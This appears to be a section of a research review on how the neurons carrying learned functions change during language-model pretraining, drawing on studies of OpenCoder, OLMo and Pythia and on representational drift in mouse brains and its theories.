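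The last error was to divide turnover by the number of steps to get a rate. Turnover doesn't grow in proportion to the number of steps, because a set cannot lose more than all its members and some neurons that leave come back. At around 84 billion tokens, Wilam found a turnover beyond noise of 0.19 over 1,000 steps and 0.40 over 20,000 to 30,000. Dividing 0.40 by 25 gives 0.016 per 1,000 steps, about a twelfth of the 0.19 he measured. He first tried to correct this by fitting a curve that started at zero turnover for a gap of zero steps, but two draws differ by 16% even at a single checkpoint. He now subtracts the noise and compares only gaps of similar length. An earlier draft described the rate of change as roughly constant, but it keeps falling when measured this way.

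### What a failure to find settling can exclude

The corrected rule accepts a date only if the set was below the threshold earlier and stays above it for at least two further checkpoints. Two ways of choosing the comparison checkpoint must also agree. None of the 169 constructs meets these conditions, but that alone is weak evidence, because a strict enough rule would find no settling in any data.

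To find out what his rule could detect, Wilam altered the measured turnover curves so that the carrier sets settled at a known point in training, and added noise from other constructs. He used five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, made the settling either abrupt or gradual, and ran 338 trials of each combination.

| Artificial settling | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Abrupt, at any of the five dates | 99.1–99.4% |
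| Gradual, up to 500 billion tokens | 99.4–100% |
| Gradual, at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens | 0% |
| None (unaltered curves) | 0 of 338 |

The test makes it unlikely that any carrier set settled abruptly between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, or gradually before about 500 billion. It cannot exclude later gradual settling, which would still have been under way when the record ended. The rule also cannot detect settling at the last two checkpoints, because it needs two later checkpoints to confirm it.

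All this comes from one training run of one model and from one author, who describes the method and its application in two companion preprints. Wilam corrected the settling rule after reading the data and then tested its power on the same curves. He had predicted settling, and the corrections removed every apparent case of it, so they don't look like an attempt to rescue his hypothesis. Still, they produced the paper's main result, and someone should apply the final rule unchanged to another model. So far Wilam has checked only which constructs the method could read in Pythia-1.4B. It could read 166 of the 188 he had built prompts for, compared with 169 in OpenCoder, and the two sets were not identical.

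### Fluctuations between neighbouring checkpoints

A network's behaviour can also fluctuate between checkpoints. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tested seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. The largest model's scores kept rising and falling from one checkpoint to the next in every category except translation. Over the last fifth of its checkpoints, its multiple-choice score averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.029. Its answers to many questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

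Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on a science test varied over a range of 1.7% during the final 30 checkpoints. They also trained ten such models with different random seeds and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints tended to have scores that varied more between seeds ($R^2 = 0.82$) and between data orders ($R^2 = 0.86$).

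These studies measure test scores, so they cannot confirm that neurons change roles, but they show that a single checkpoint may not represent its stage of training. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of this: the weights fluctuate, and the measurement is noisy even when the weights are fixed. Drawing the prompts twice measures only the second. If training moves the weights back and forth, two neighbouring checkpoints really do differ. That difference counts as turnover no matter how many prompts one uses, even if it is gone 1,000 steps later.

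Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints before testing may reduce the noise. Nishida and colleagues found that this made scores steadier. Wang and colleagues averaged four checkpoints at a time and found that scores followed training progress more closely on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On RACE, a reading test, the rank correlation between score and progress rose from 0.237 to 0.745. Averaging could also be useful for carrier sets. If sets computed from averaged checkpoints changed much less, a good part of their turnover would be short-lived fluctuation.

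A defective checkpoint file can make neurons appear to change when they did not. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the released Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 is defective and leaves it out. Anyone who used it could mistake the defect for a sudden change in many neurons, followed by an equally sudden recovery at step 117,000.

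## Which neurons carry a learned function as training continues

Once a model has learned something, the same neurons might carry it for the rest of training, or training might keep replacing them while the model's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call the second pattern representational drift. They have recorded it in animals whose behaviour was stable while the neurons carrying a representation changed over days and weeks.

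Language models seem to show both patterns. Wilam found continual replacement in OpenCoder-1.5B. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that a few dozen neurons in Pythia-1B handle much of subject-verb agreement, and that this group stays mostly the same once it has formed.

### Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B

Wilam separately measured how well the model predicts tokens that a construct's grammar determines, how much those predictions worsen when he removes the construct's carrier set, and which neurons are in that set.

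He measured the predictions at positions where the grammar decides what comes next, such as the colon after "for x in y". Only 16 of the 169 constructs have such positions, and he got 24 series of loss values from them. From 4.19 to 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15 series, stayed flat in 6 and rose in 3. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed flat in 20, rose in 4 and fell in none. At these positions, the model had finished improving within the first 4% of the run. It had not learned everything about the constructs by then, because where code reuses a name that a loop has introduced, the loss also levelled off, but above the best achievable value.

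To measure how much the model relies on a carrier set, Wilam compared the loss after removing it with the average loss after removing random sets of the same size. Losses are in nats, the unit used when the loss is computed with natural logarithms.

| Training tokens | Extra loss, median (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs with extra loss above zero | Constructs exceeding all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
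| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

An extra 0.40 nats means the correct token typically gets about two thirds of the probability it would have had if a random set had been removed instead ($e^{-0.40} \approx 0.67$). Wilam concludes that reliance grows until the end of training. The evidence is stronger for the first 4% than for the rest, because the last two intervals overlap almost completely and the counts of constructs do not change. The size of the effect also depends on how he standardises the activations. When he treated all kinds of position alike, the final figure was 0.73 rather than 0.40.

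None of the 169 carrier sets settled, but they changed more slowly as training continued. Between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, turnover beyond noise fell from 0.54 at the start of the record to 0.19 at 84 billion tokens. Between checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart, it fell from 0.53 at the start of the later period to 0.35 at the end. Its maximum possible value is roughly 0.73 to 0.80, because the measurement is noisy and the sets of any two constructs overlap somewhat. At the start of the record, turnover over the longer gap reached 97% of its maximum, so training replaced almost the whole set.

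### Whether the old carriers still matter

A neuron may leave the top 5% and still contribute to the same function. To test this, Wilam took the carrier sets from 84 billion tokens and removed them from the final model, whose own carrier sets included 14% of those neurons. Removing an old set hurt performance by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing a random set. The interval ran from -0.01 to 0.42, so he could not distinguish the old carriers from random neurons for the constructs as a group. The effect was also 0.28 nats weaker than that of removing the current set. He concludes that the neurons in the carrier set at a given time carry the function.

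This conclusion is too strong for some constructs. Wilam could test 14 old sets, and for 4 of them, removal did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets. For each construct, that would happen by chance about once in 321 tries, so these four old sets still contained neurons that mattered. A typical old set shares about 1,000 neurons with the current set, and those may be the ones that mattered. Removing only the old set's other neurons would show whether neurons that have left a carrier set keep any of its function.

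The information itself stayed available. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, recognised a construct with a median accuracy of 99.8% to 99.9% at each of the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it.

Many neurons that leave a carrier set come back. Wilam counted 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and 57% of them ended in a return to the same set. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Of the comparison neurons, which were outside the set at the same moment, 17% entered it later. But the sets as a whole did not return to an earlier composition. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at every checkpoint was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam therefore describes the set at any checkpoint as a changing sample from a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct.

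The comparison probably exaggerates how special the returning neurons are. A third of the neurons that left a set were still among the top 10% for that construct, whereas a comparison neuron could rank anywhere outside the top 5%. A neuron just below the cut-off is more likely to cross it than one far below, whether or not it has been in the set before. A neuron can still be close to the cut-off even after its response falls by more than the noise. A fairer comparison would also match neurons by their current response.

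Of the neurons that left a construct's carrier set, 97% moved into the set of another construct. This is weak evidence that they changed roles, because 169 sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, cover most of the network, and 88% would be expected to move into another set by chance.

### Facts in OLMo-7B

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found that the neurons most important for factual recall also keep changing. They tested OLMo-7B with 906 subject-object pairs from 12 relations. Some relations cover ordinary facts, such as a country's capital, while others cover the last letter of a word or the religion people associate with a name.

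They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. If $x$ is the residual stream, $o_i$ is what neuron $i$ adds to it, and $w$ is the correct answer, the neuron's importance is

$$I_i = \log p(w \mid x + o_i) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

At each checkpoint they listed the 1% of neurons with the largest importance, positive or negative. OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so the list holds about 3,500. They then compared neighbouring checkpoints by the Jaccard overlap $J$, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of equal length, the share of neurons that stays on the list from one checkpoint to the next is $2J/(1+J)$.

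The Jaccard overlap between the lists from consecutive checkpoints peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. So at most 18.5% of the neurons on the list stayed on it from one checkpoint to the next, and only about 9% did at the end. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.5%.

Wilam's carrier sets in OpenCoder changed less than the OLMo lists. OLMo-7B and OpenCoder both process about 4.2 million tokens per step, so gaps in steps are comparable. Late in training, about half of an OpenCoder carrier set remained after 50,000 to 100,000 steps, even before correction for noise, and the late OLMo checkpoints appear to be about 100,000 steps apart. Some of the difference may be measurement noise in the OLMo lists. Wang and colleagues did not measure this noise by repeating the ranking with a second sample of prompts at the same checkpoint.

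They also removed the top 1% of feed-forward neurons at each checkpoint. The share of items for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens fell by an average of 96%. This fits Wilam's conclusion that the top neurons at each checkpoint carry the function, even though the list changes between checkpoints. But the paper gives no result for removing random sets of neurons. Removing neurons chosen for their large effect on the output could harm the model's predictions on almost any text.

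Between steps 100,000 and 600,000, the Jaccard overlap averaged 25.3% in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, compared with 6.1% in OLMo-7B. In each layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small router sends every token to 8 of 64 separate feed-forward networks. Removing the top 1% of neurons lowered its performance by 35%. Wang and colleagues conclude that this architecture leads to stable neurons and that stability makes the model robust. Both conclusions rest on a comparison of two models, which also differ in depth, training data and length of training. The routing may also explain part of the stability. A neuron can affect an answer only if the router selects its network, so if the router keeps sending the test prompts to the same networks, fewer neurons are candidates for the list.

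### Larger components of the same model

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that OLMo-7B's feed-forward layers are stable while its attention heads keep changing. They studied 40 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart, and the final model. For each predicted token, they traced back through the network to find the heads and feed-forward layers that had contributed more than a set amount. They called a component general if it contributed across all kinds of token, and answer-specific if it contributed only to the answers for particular facts. Entity components lie in between, as do relation-answer components, which contribute to the answers for a whole relation such as "capital of".

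The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Of the general heads, 95% were still general at the next checkpoint. Only 48% of answer-specific heads kept their role, while 29% became inactive. Most of the 32 feed-forward layers stayed general, though many temporarily took on relation-answer roles around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80%.

The finding about feed-forward layers is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, because a layer of 11,008 neurons can contribute to every answer throughout training even if different neurons produce that contribution at different times. Hakimi and colleagues warn that large units tend to look general, and they lacked the computing resources to examine single neurons.

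Some of the switching among heads may come from how the roles are defined. A head counts as relation-answer if it contributes to more than 10% of a relation's answers, and each relation has only 12 to 20 facts. With one-token answers, a head that contributes to one fact is answer-specific, and a head that contributes to two or three is relation-answer. A head's label can therefore change when its contribution crosses the threshold for just one more fact.

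Hakimi and colleagues also report that the answer-specific heads in the final model had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2 with those in the previous checkpoint. But that checkpoint is from step 200,000 and the final model is from about step 651,000, so more than two thirds of training lies between them. The low overlap shows that the set of answer-specific heads changed, but not that it changed quickly.

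### Changes that have a direction

In two cases, the neurons that carry related functions became more alike during training, so neurons were not just exchanged at random.

In Wilam's data, an indented "for" and one at the start of a line are different tokens with unrelated input vectors but the same grammatical role. At the first checkpoint, the carrier sets of the two tokens shared 44% of the neurons they could have shared given the noise, and by the end they shared 59%. The share also rose for the other eleven constructs that have two such tokens.

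The other concerns languages. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) traced neurons for 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", through the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They collected English sentences with and without each concept and machine-translated them. They then scored each neuron's expertise for a concept in each language by how well its activation separates the two kinds of sentence, measured by average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve). For each concept, the correlation between the neurons' scores in two languages shows whether the same neurons are experts in both.

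These correlations increased during training, and shared experts appeared mainly in the middle layers. Riemenschneider and Frank confirmed the main results on the larger BLOOM-7B1 and also followed a small model of their own with more frequent checkpoints. To test whether shared experts affect the output, they used Spanish text to find the neurons for a concept, then manipulated those neurons while the model was writing. Late in training, the model then wrote coherent English text related to the concept.

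A rising correlation between languages does not measure how much each language's set of experts changed. A neuron that first responds only to "casa" might later respond to "house" as well, and would then join the English experts without leaving the Spanish ones. The correlation could also rise if training replaced the English experts with neurons that already responded to the Spanish word. Comparing each language's experts with its own earlier experts would distinguish the two cases.

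### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

The best evidence that the same neurons keep carrying a function comes from Yao and colleagues, who studied sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". To choose "are" over "is", the model has to match the verb to the plural "keys" despite the singular "cabinet" in between. They followed this ability in Pythia-1B and in ten copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds.

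Rather than remove Pythia-1B's 131,072 feed-forward neurons one at a time, Yao and colleagues estimated their effects from gradients. Let $m$ be the log of the probability of the correct verb form divided by that of the wrong one, and let $a_i$ be a neuron's activation at the subject. The neuron's score is the average over sentences of

$$a_i \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

The gradient indicates how much $m$ changes per unit of activation, so multiplying it by the neuron's activation estimates how much the neuron adds to the model's preference for the correct form. The gradient is calculated on a version of the model whose nonlinear parts are fixed at their current values, which reduces noise. Scoring all the neurons at one token position takes about 40 seconds on one GPU.

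Since these scores are only estimates, they checked the highest-ranked neurons by intervening on them. Let $G$ be the average of $m$. A set of neurons is necessary to the extent that $G$ falls towards zero when each neuron is held at its average activation. It is sufficient to the extent that $G$ reverses when the neurons get the activations from the matching sentence with the other number ("key" instead of "keys"). For example, a small circuit in the final model, which they selected partly by hand, has 18 neurons and one attention head. Averaging these components lowered $G$ from 3.48 to 0.76, and swapping their activations changed it to -2.29, while swapping the subject itself gives -3.48. Hence

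$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 83\%$$

To follow the circuit through training, they searched each checkpoint for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The last column below shows turnover, as Wilam defines it, calculated from their counts.

| Step | Neurons in the set | Also in the previous set | Share of the previous set that left |
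|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 87% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 52% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 5% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 29% |

The model already chose the correct verb in 99% of test pairs at step 2,000, and in 95% at the end of training. While its behaviour stayed about the same, the set shrank from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen. Most of the neurons in each smaller set came from the larger one before it, and 18 of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were still in it at the end. The set sizes are approximate because Yao and colleagues tested only power-of-two sizes and interpolated between them.

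Eight of the ten smaller models followed a similar course, with the set shrinking from 345–766 neurons at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The other two had loss spikes late in training. In one, none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was in the final set of 30, although the model's ability to make verbs agree did not get worse. The other lost much of this ability and relearned it, and only 1 of its 35 neurons stayed in the set. Neurons therefore typically stay in the set when training is undisturbed, but the first of these two models shows that a network can replace the whole set and still perform the task.

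### A stable neuron with a new route

Even a neuron that stays in the set may contribute in a new way. Attention heads carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. At step 2,000, the leading head of Pythia-1B was head 7 of layer 15, with a score of 49%. Head 7 of layer 13 had overtaken it by step 18,000, and at the end of training the layer 15 head scored 4% and the layer 13 head 67%. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models, and the three highest-scoring heads were never the same at the end as at step 2,000.

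To find which attention head a neuron acted through, the researchers changed the neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated this while preventing one head from passing on the change. The part of the effect that disappeared must have gone through that head. Neurons that first acted through the head in layer 15 gradually switched to the one in layer 13.

These neurons would look stable to someone tracking them by index. They still respond to whether the subject is singular or plural, and they still influence the verb. But their influence now depends on a different part of the network, a change that neither their activation profiles nor a list of the most important neurons would show.

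Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, also report gradual refinement without abrupt transitions. They studied semantic roles, which specify who did what to whom in a sentence. Just 28 nodes (components of the network) accounted for 89–92% of the effect they attributed to each circuit. According to Wilam's summary of the paper, the circuits in Pythia-1B became necessary between steps 32 and 512. The 20 most important nodes had largely stabilised between steps 128 and 5,000, with a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.6 (at least 15 of 20 nodes in common). After that, training mainly changed the strengths of the connections between nodes. In analyses of this kind, a node is usually an attention head or a whole feed-forward layer, so the neurons inside a stable node may still change.

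### How both findings can hold

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how researchers count overlap. Yao and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set. When a set of 555 neurons shrinks to 83, and 70 of those 83 were in the old set, the overlap is 84%, but turnover as Wilam defines it is 87%. Both numbers are correct, because the 70 shared neurons are most of the new set but only a small part of the old one. The agreement set persists by both measures only after step 18,000.

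The sets also differ in size. A carrier set in OpenCoder has 7,373 neurons, more than 200 times as many as the final agreement set, and rankings tend to be less reliable further down. When Yao and colleagues changed one detail of their scoring method, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. Larger sets may therefore change more partly because they contain more neurons of middling importance. Wilam's data suggest that this is not the full explanation, since the rate of change hardly depended on his cut-off. Over long gaps, the neurons with the strongest responses also kept their order only slightly better than the weaker ones. However, he did not test sets of 20 or 30 neurons.

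The results also depend on how neurons are chosen. A neuron belongs to a carrier set because it responds to a construct, whether or not it affects the prediction. Since the set has a fixed size, it could contain a small stable core that affects the prediction and thousands of other neurons that enter and leave the set during training. A fully stable core is unlikely for most constructs, however. If one had persisted since 84 billion tokens, removing the old carriers would have removed it too, and should have done about as much damage as removing the current ones. It did less damage for 11 of 14 constructs. Choosing neurons by their effect doesn't guarantee stability either, since Wang and colleagues did so and found the highest turnover of all. But their lists always contain 1% of the neurons and combine 12 relations, whereas the agreement set covers one rule and contains only as many neurons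 as that rule needs.

Widely spaced checkpoints usually show more turnover, but they miss every neuron that leaves and returns between them. The last two gaps in the agreement study are 32,000 and 93,000 steps long, while neurons that returned to a carrier set in OpenCoder were typically away for 10,000 steps. The studies also cover different lengths of training. The agreement neurons stayed from roughly 40 billion tokens to the end of Pythia's run at about 300 billion, but Wilam's old carriers had to last from 84 billion tokens to 2 trillion. A small core could persist through the shorter period and still be gone by the end of the longer one.

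One could test these explanations by applying the gradient method to Python constructs at Wilam's 35 checkpoints. If the 30 highest-ranked neurons stayed the same while the rest of the carrier set changed, the size and choice of the sets would explain most of the disagreement. If those 30 neurons also changed, the longer training run or a difference between the two models would be the more likely explanation.

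## Why neurons keep changing after behaviour has settled

Neuroscientists faced this question before anyone asked it about language models. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in the parietal cortex of five mice for a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white or black walls at the start showed which way to turn for a reward. They had already mastered the task, and their performance stayed mostly stable. On a given day, the activity of about 29% of the active neurons predicted the type of trial, but only about 2% of neurons predicted it on every day the researchers could identify them. In other mice, inhibiting the parietal cortex lowered performance from about 85% correct to just above chance, so the task seems to depend on this region even though its neurons kept changing.

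### Smells in the mouse brain

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded 379 neurons in the piriform cortex, a region that responds to smells, in six mice over 32 days. Every eight days they presented four or eight odours, seven times each, and compared how strongly each neuron responded to each odour. Within one day, the responses to repeated presentations agreed closely ($R^2 = 0.94$, where 1 is perfect agreement). The agreement fell to 0.52 after 8 days, 0.31 after 16 and 0.08 after 32. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses throughout. The share of neurons responding to an odour hardly changed, so the region as a whole had not become less responsive.

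An electrode might lose one neuron and pick up its neighbour, which would look like drift. To rule this out, Schoonover and colleagues compared the shapes of the neurons' electrical spikes, which had a median correlation of 0.97 between the first and last day. A second experiment gives better evidence against this explanation. Five mice smelled one panel of odours every day and, from day 16, a set of unfamiliar odours every eight days. The researchers treated the responses of all the neurons to one odour as a vector and measured how fast it turned, where 90 degrees means no similarity remained. It turned by 0.4 degrees a day for familiar odours and 0.9 for unfamiliar ones. Both figures come from the same neurons in the same sessions, so a failure to track the neurons would have affected both. When daily exposure stopped, the responses to both kinds of odour drifted at about 1 degree a day.

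After the researchers paired one odour with a foot shock, the mice kept retreating from it, even though its representation in the piriform cortex drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. However, the mice may not have relied on this region to recognise the odour. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses over months in the olfactory bulb, one stage earlier in the pathway. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* points out that some drift in recordings may also reflect changes in running or arousal. This problem does not arise when checkpoints are tested on identical text.

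### Who corrects for the drift

If the neurons that carry information change, whatever uses that information may have to change too. Rule, Loback and colleagues tested this on the recordings from the maze in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020). Of the neurons that responded strongly to a location, 60% changed their preferred location within two weeks and 80% within the 30 days. They then estimated the mouse's position, speed and heading from weighted sums of the neurons' activity. Weights fitted to one day worked less well on other days. A single set of weights fitted to several days worked better than it would have if the responses had drifted at random, but worse than weights fitted to each day separately. Adjusting the weights by roughly 12% to 25% per session was enough to match the daily fits.

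Artificial networks can need the same correction. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a network that kept performing well while its hidden weights drifted, because training continually realigned the output weights. When the output weights stayed fixed and the hidden weights drifted without a learning signal, performance got worse. Training can therefore still be acting on a function after behaviour has settled. One could test for this in OpenCoder by training a linear probe at one checkpoint and applying it unchanged to later checkpoints. If its accuracy fell while probes newly trained on those checkpoints stayed accurate, the layers after the probed one would probably have had to adjust as well.

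### Directions that leave the loss unchanged

A network can change without getting worse only if different weights give the same output. Suppose a network has to reproduce a positive number $x$ using two neurons, and each neuron's output weight equals its input weight. With weights $u_1$ and $u_2$, the output is

$$u_1(u_1x) + u_2(u_2x) = (u_1^2 + u_2^2)\,x$$

The network's output is correct whenever $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = 1$. The first neuron produces all of the output with weights $(1, 0)$, 64% of it with $(0.8, 0.6)$, and none of it with $(0, 1)$. The solutions form a circle, and the loss is the same everywhere on it. A researcher who examined the network at $(1, 0)$ and again at $(0, 1)$ would find the same output produced entirely by a different neuron.

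Such a circle makes drift possible, but something still has to move the weights along it. In this example ordinary gradient descent cannot, because each update multiplies both weights by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. This is no longer true if the network has two numbers to reproduce. Its two neurons can then respond to

$$x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta \quad\text{and}\quad -x_1\sin\theta + x_2\cos\theta$$

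for any angle $\theta$, and if the output weights turn by the same angle, the output doesn't change. At $\theta = 0$ the first neuron carries $x_1$, and at 90 degrees it carries $x_2$.

### How gradient noise causes drift

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how fast training moves a network of this kind through its equally good solutions. Their network is trained to reproduce its $n$ inputs using at least $n$ linear neurons. Training uses one random example at a time, with learning rate $\eta$ and a penalty $\gamma$ on large weights.

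At a solution, the gradient averaged over all examples is zero, but the gradient for a single example usually isn't. Each update therefore pushes the weights slightly away from the set of solutions. The average loss is higher there, so later updates tend to push them back. The weights keep jittering around the solutions, with a variance proportional to the learning rate $\eta$.

When the weights are exactly at a solution, the gradient for a single example has no component along the set of solutions, but when they are slightly off, it has one proportional to their distance from the set. The direction of this component depends on the example. Because all the solutions are equally good, later updates don't tend to undo the resulting movements along the set, which add up to a random walk.

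The length of a sideways step is proportional to $\eta$ times the distance from the set of solutions, so its mean square is proportional to $\eta^2$ times the variance of the jitter. This variance is itself proportional to $\eta$, which makes the drift proportional to $\eta^3$. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the exact result is

$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4(n-1)(n+2)}{16(1-\gamma)}$$

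where $D$ is half the mean squared angle by which the representation of an input turns per step. For $n = 1$ the drift is zero, as in the first example above.

The derivation predicts faster drift at a higher learning rate, and in this network doubling the learning rate makes drift eight times as fast. It also predicts slower drift for inputs presented often, because the gradient tends to preserve the responses to them. If one input accounts for half of all presentations, the formula for large networks gives it a drift rate about 46% of that for the others. This agrees with the slower drift of responses to familiar odours, which Pashakhanloo and Koulakov set out to explain. But the pattern does not hold throughout the brain. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* cites studies of the hippocampus in which experience made responses less stable.

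Two differences make these results hard to apply to a transformer. First, neurons in the linear network can exchange inputs by rotation, which a transformer's nonlinearity mostly prevents. A transformer must have other flat directions, for example between near-duplicate neurons that can share a task in different proportions. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expect their predictions to hold for nonlinear networks but do not test this. Second, the noise in their network comes from the weight penalty. Without the penalty, the network could reproduce every example exactly and the drift would vanish. A language model has gradient noise even without a penalty, because the next token is rarely certain.

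### Drift towards flatter solutions

Solutions with the same loss can differ in other ways, and training may favour some of them. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, illustrate this with a network that has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss

$$L(x, y) = (xy)^2$$

The loss is zero everywhere on the line $y = 0$, but the valley around that line is steeper where $x$ is large. Suppose the weights are at $(3, 0)$ and noise moves $y$ to 0.1. The gradient is

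$$(2xy^2,\; 2x^2y) = (0.06,\; 1.8)$$

so the next update mainly pushes $y$ back towards zero but also reduces $x$ slightly. If the noise moves $y$ to $-0.1$ instead, the second component changes sign and the first doesn't. The movements in $y$ cancel out over time, while the small reductions in $x$ accumulate. The weights thus drift towards the flatter part of the valley, although the loss at the bottom is zero everywhere. This tendency is called implicit regularisation, since it acts like a penalty on steepness that nobody added to the loss.

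In a network with many neurons, switching some off can make the loss flatter, because small changes to an inactive neuron's weights do not affect the output. Ratzon and colleagues trained networks to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it ran along a corridor. The loss fell quickly and levelled off. The share of active neurons then declined over a much longer period, while the remaining ones became more informative about the animal's position. They found similar changes in four sets of recordings from the hippocampus of mice and rats. As the animals got used to an environment, fewer cells were active, or fewer responded to particular places.

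They conclude that learning has three overlapping phases. The network first learns the task, then drifts towards flatter solutions, and finally drifts without a preferred direction once it can get no flatter. Overall activity changes during the second phase and is constant in the third, but individual neurons change their responses in both. The learning algorithm also affects whether drift occurs. Without added noise, nothing changed after the initial learning under plain gradient descent, but the drift towards sparser activity still occurred with Adam.

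Some of Wilam's measurements in OpenCoder resemble this sequence. For most constructs, the raw size of the response shrank while the loss stayed constant. For 90 of the 169 constructs, the response then stopped shrinking, mostly between 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, although their carrier sets kept changing. The agreement circuit in Pythia, which shrank to a few dozen neurons without losing accuracy, would also fit. But neither study measured the flatness of the loss landscape. OpenCoder's overall loss was also still falling, so the responses may have shrunk because of ordinary learning elsewhere in the network.

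### How far OpenCoder's weights move

Wilam also measured how far the weights themselves move, in the three feed-forward matrices of layer 12. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant at 0.0003 after the first 2,000 steps. An Adam-type algorithm moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If the direction of each step were independent of the others, the typical distance after $T$ steps would be $\eta\sqrt{T}$. For 1,000 steps this gives

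$$0.0003 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.0095$$

The measured distance was about 0.005 to 0.006, which is 0.51 to 0.67 times the distance this free random walk would cover. Over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late in training. For a gap of 25,000 steps, those ratios correspond to distances of about 0.031 and 0.014.

Wilam infers that successive steps partly cancel and that the weights are confined to a region that shrinks during training. The exact shares depend on his assumption about which algorithm the developers used, because the OpenCoder release does not specify it. The fall from 0.65 to 0.30 depends less on that assumption, but it shows increasing cancellation only if the size of a single step stayed the same. The main run has no late checkpoints 1,000 steps apart that could be used to check this.

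During training, the carriers' rows of the matrices moved about as far as random rows of the same layer, with a difference of at most 1.4%. A carrier set may therefore change simply because the whole layer is moving.

### Testing the explanations against OpenCoder

If gradient noise alone drove the change in carrier sets, the sets should change at a steady speed while the learning rate is constant, but they changed more and more slowly. Gradient noise should also change the sets more slowly for constructs that are common in the training text, but Wilam found no such relationship. Across the 19 closely spaced checkpoints, the median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of its carriers that remained was -0.07, and late in training it was -0.03. A pilot with 30 constructs had given +0.54, but this did not replicate when Wilam repeated the analysis with 162. He considers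 the prediction about frequency refuted.

I think the result is stronger evidence against applying the theory directly to this model than against noise as a cause. A neuron belongs to more than eight carrier sets on average, so the same weights serve common and rare constructs. The frequencies also come from the public Python files, not from OpenCoder's own training data. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) derives a drift rate that depends on all the inputs to a network, including those irrelevant to its task. In a model trained on 607 programming languages, these other inputs could affect drift more than the frequency of any one Python construct does.

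The short distance the weights cover does not rule out free diffusion either. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, the weights diffuse freely only along the set of solutions. Training pulls them back in all other directions, so their total movement should also be smaller than in a free walk. Their theory does not explain why the movement shrinks during training at a constant learning rate. Perhaps fewer changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected as the model learns more.

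Weight growth may explain part of the slowing. The overall size of the three weight matrices grew by 81% to 89% during training. A change of 0.01 matters less to a neuron whose weights have nearly doubled, so carrier sets could change more slowly even if the weights kept moving at the same speed. This growth would not explain why the absolute movement of the weights also fell.

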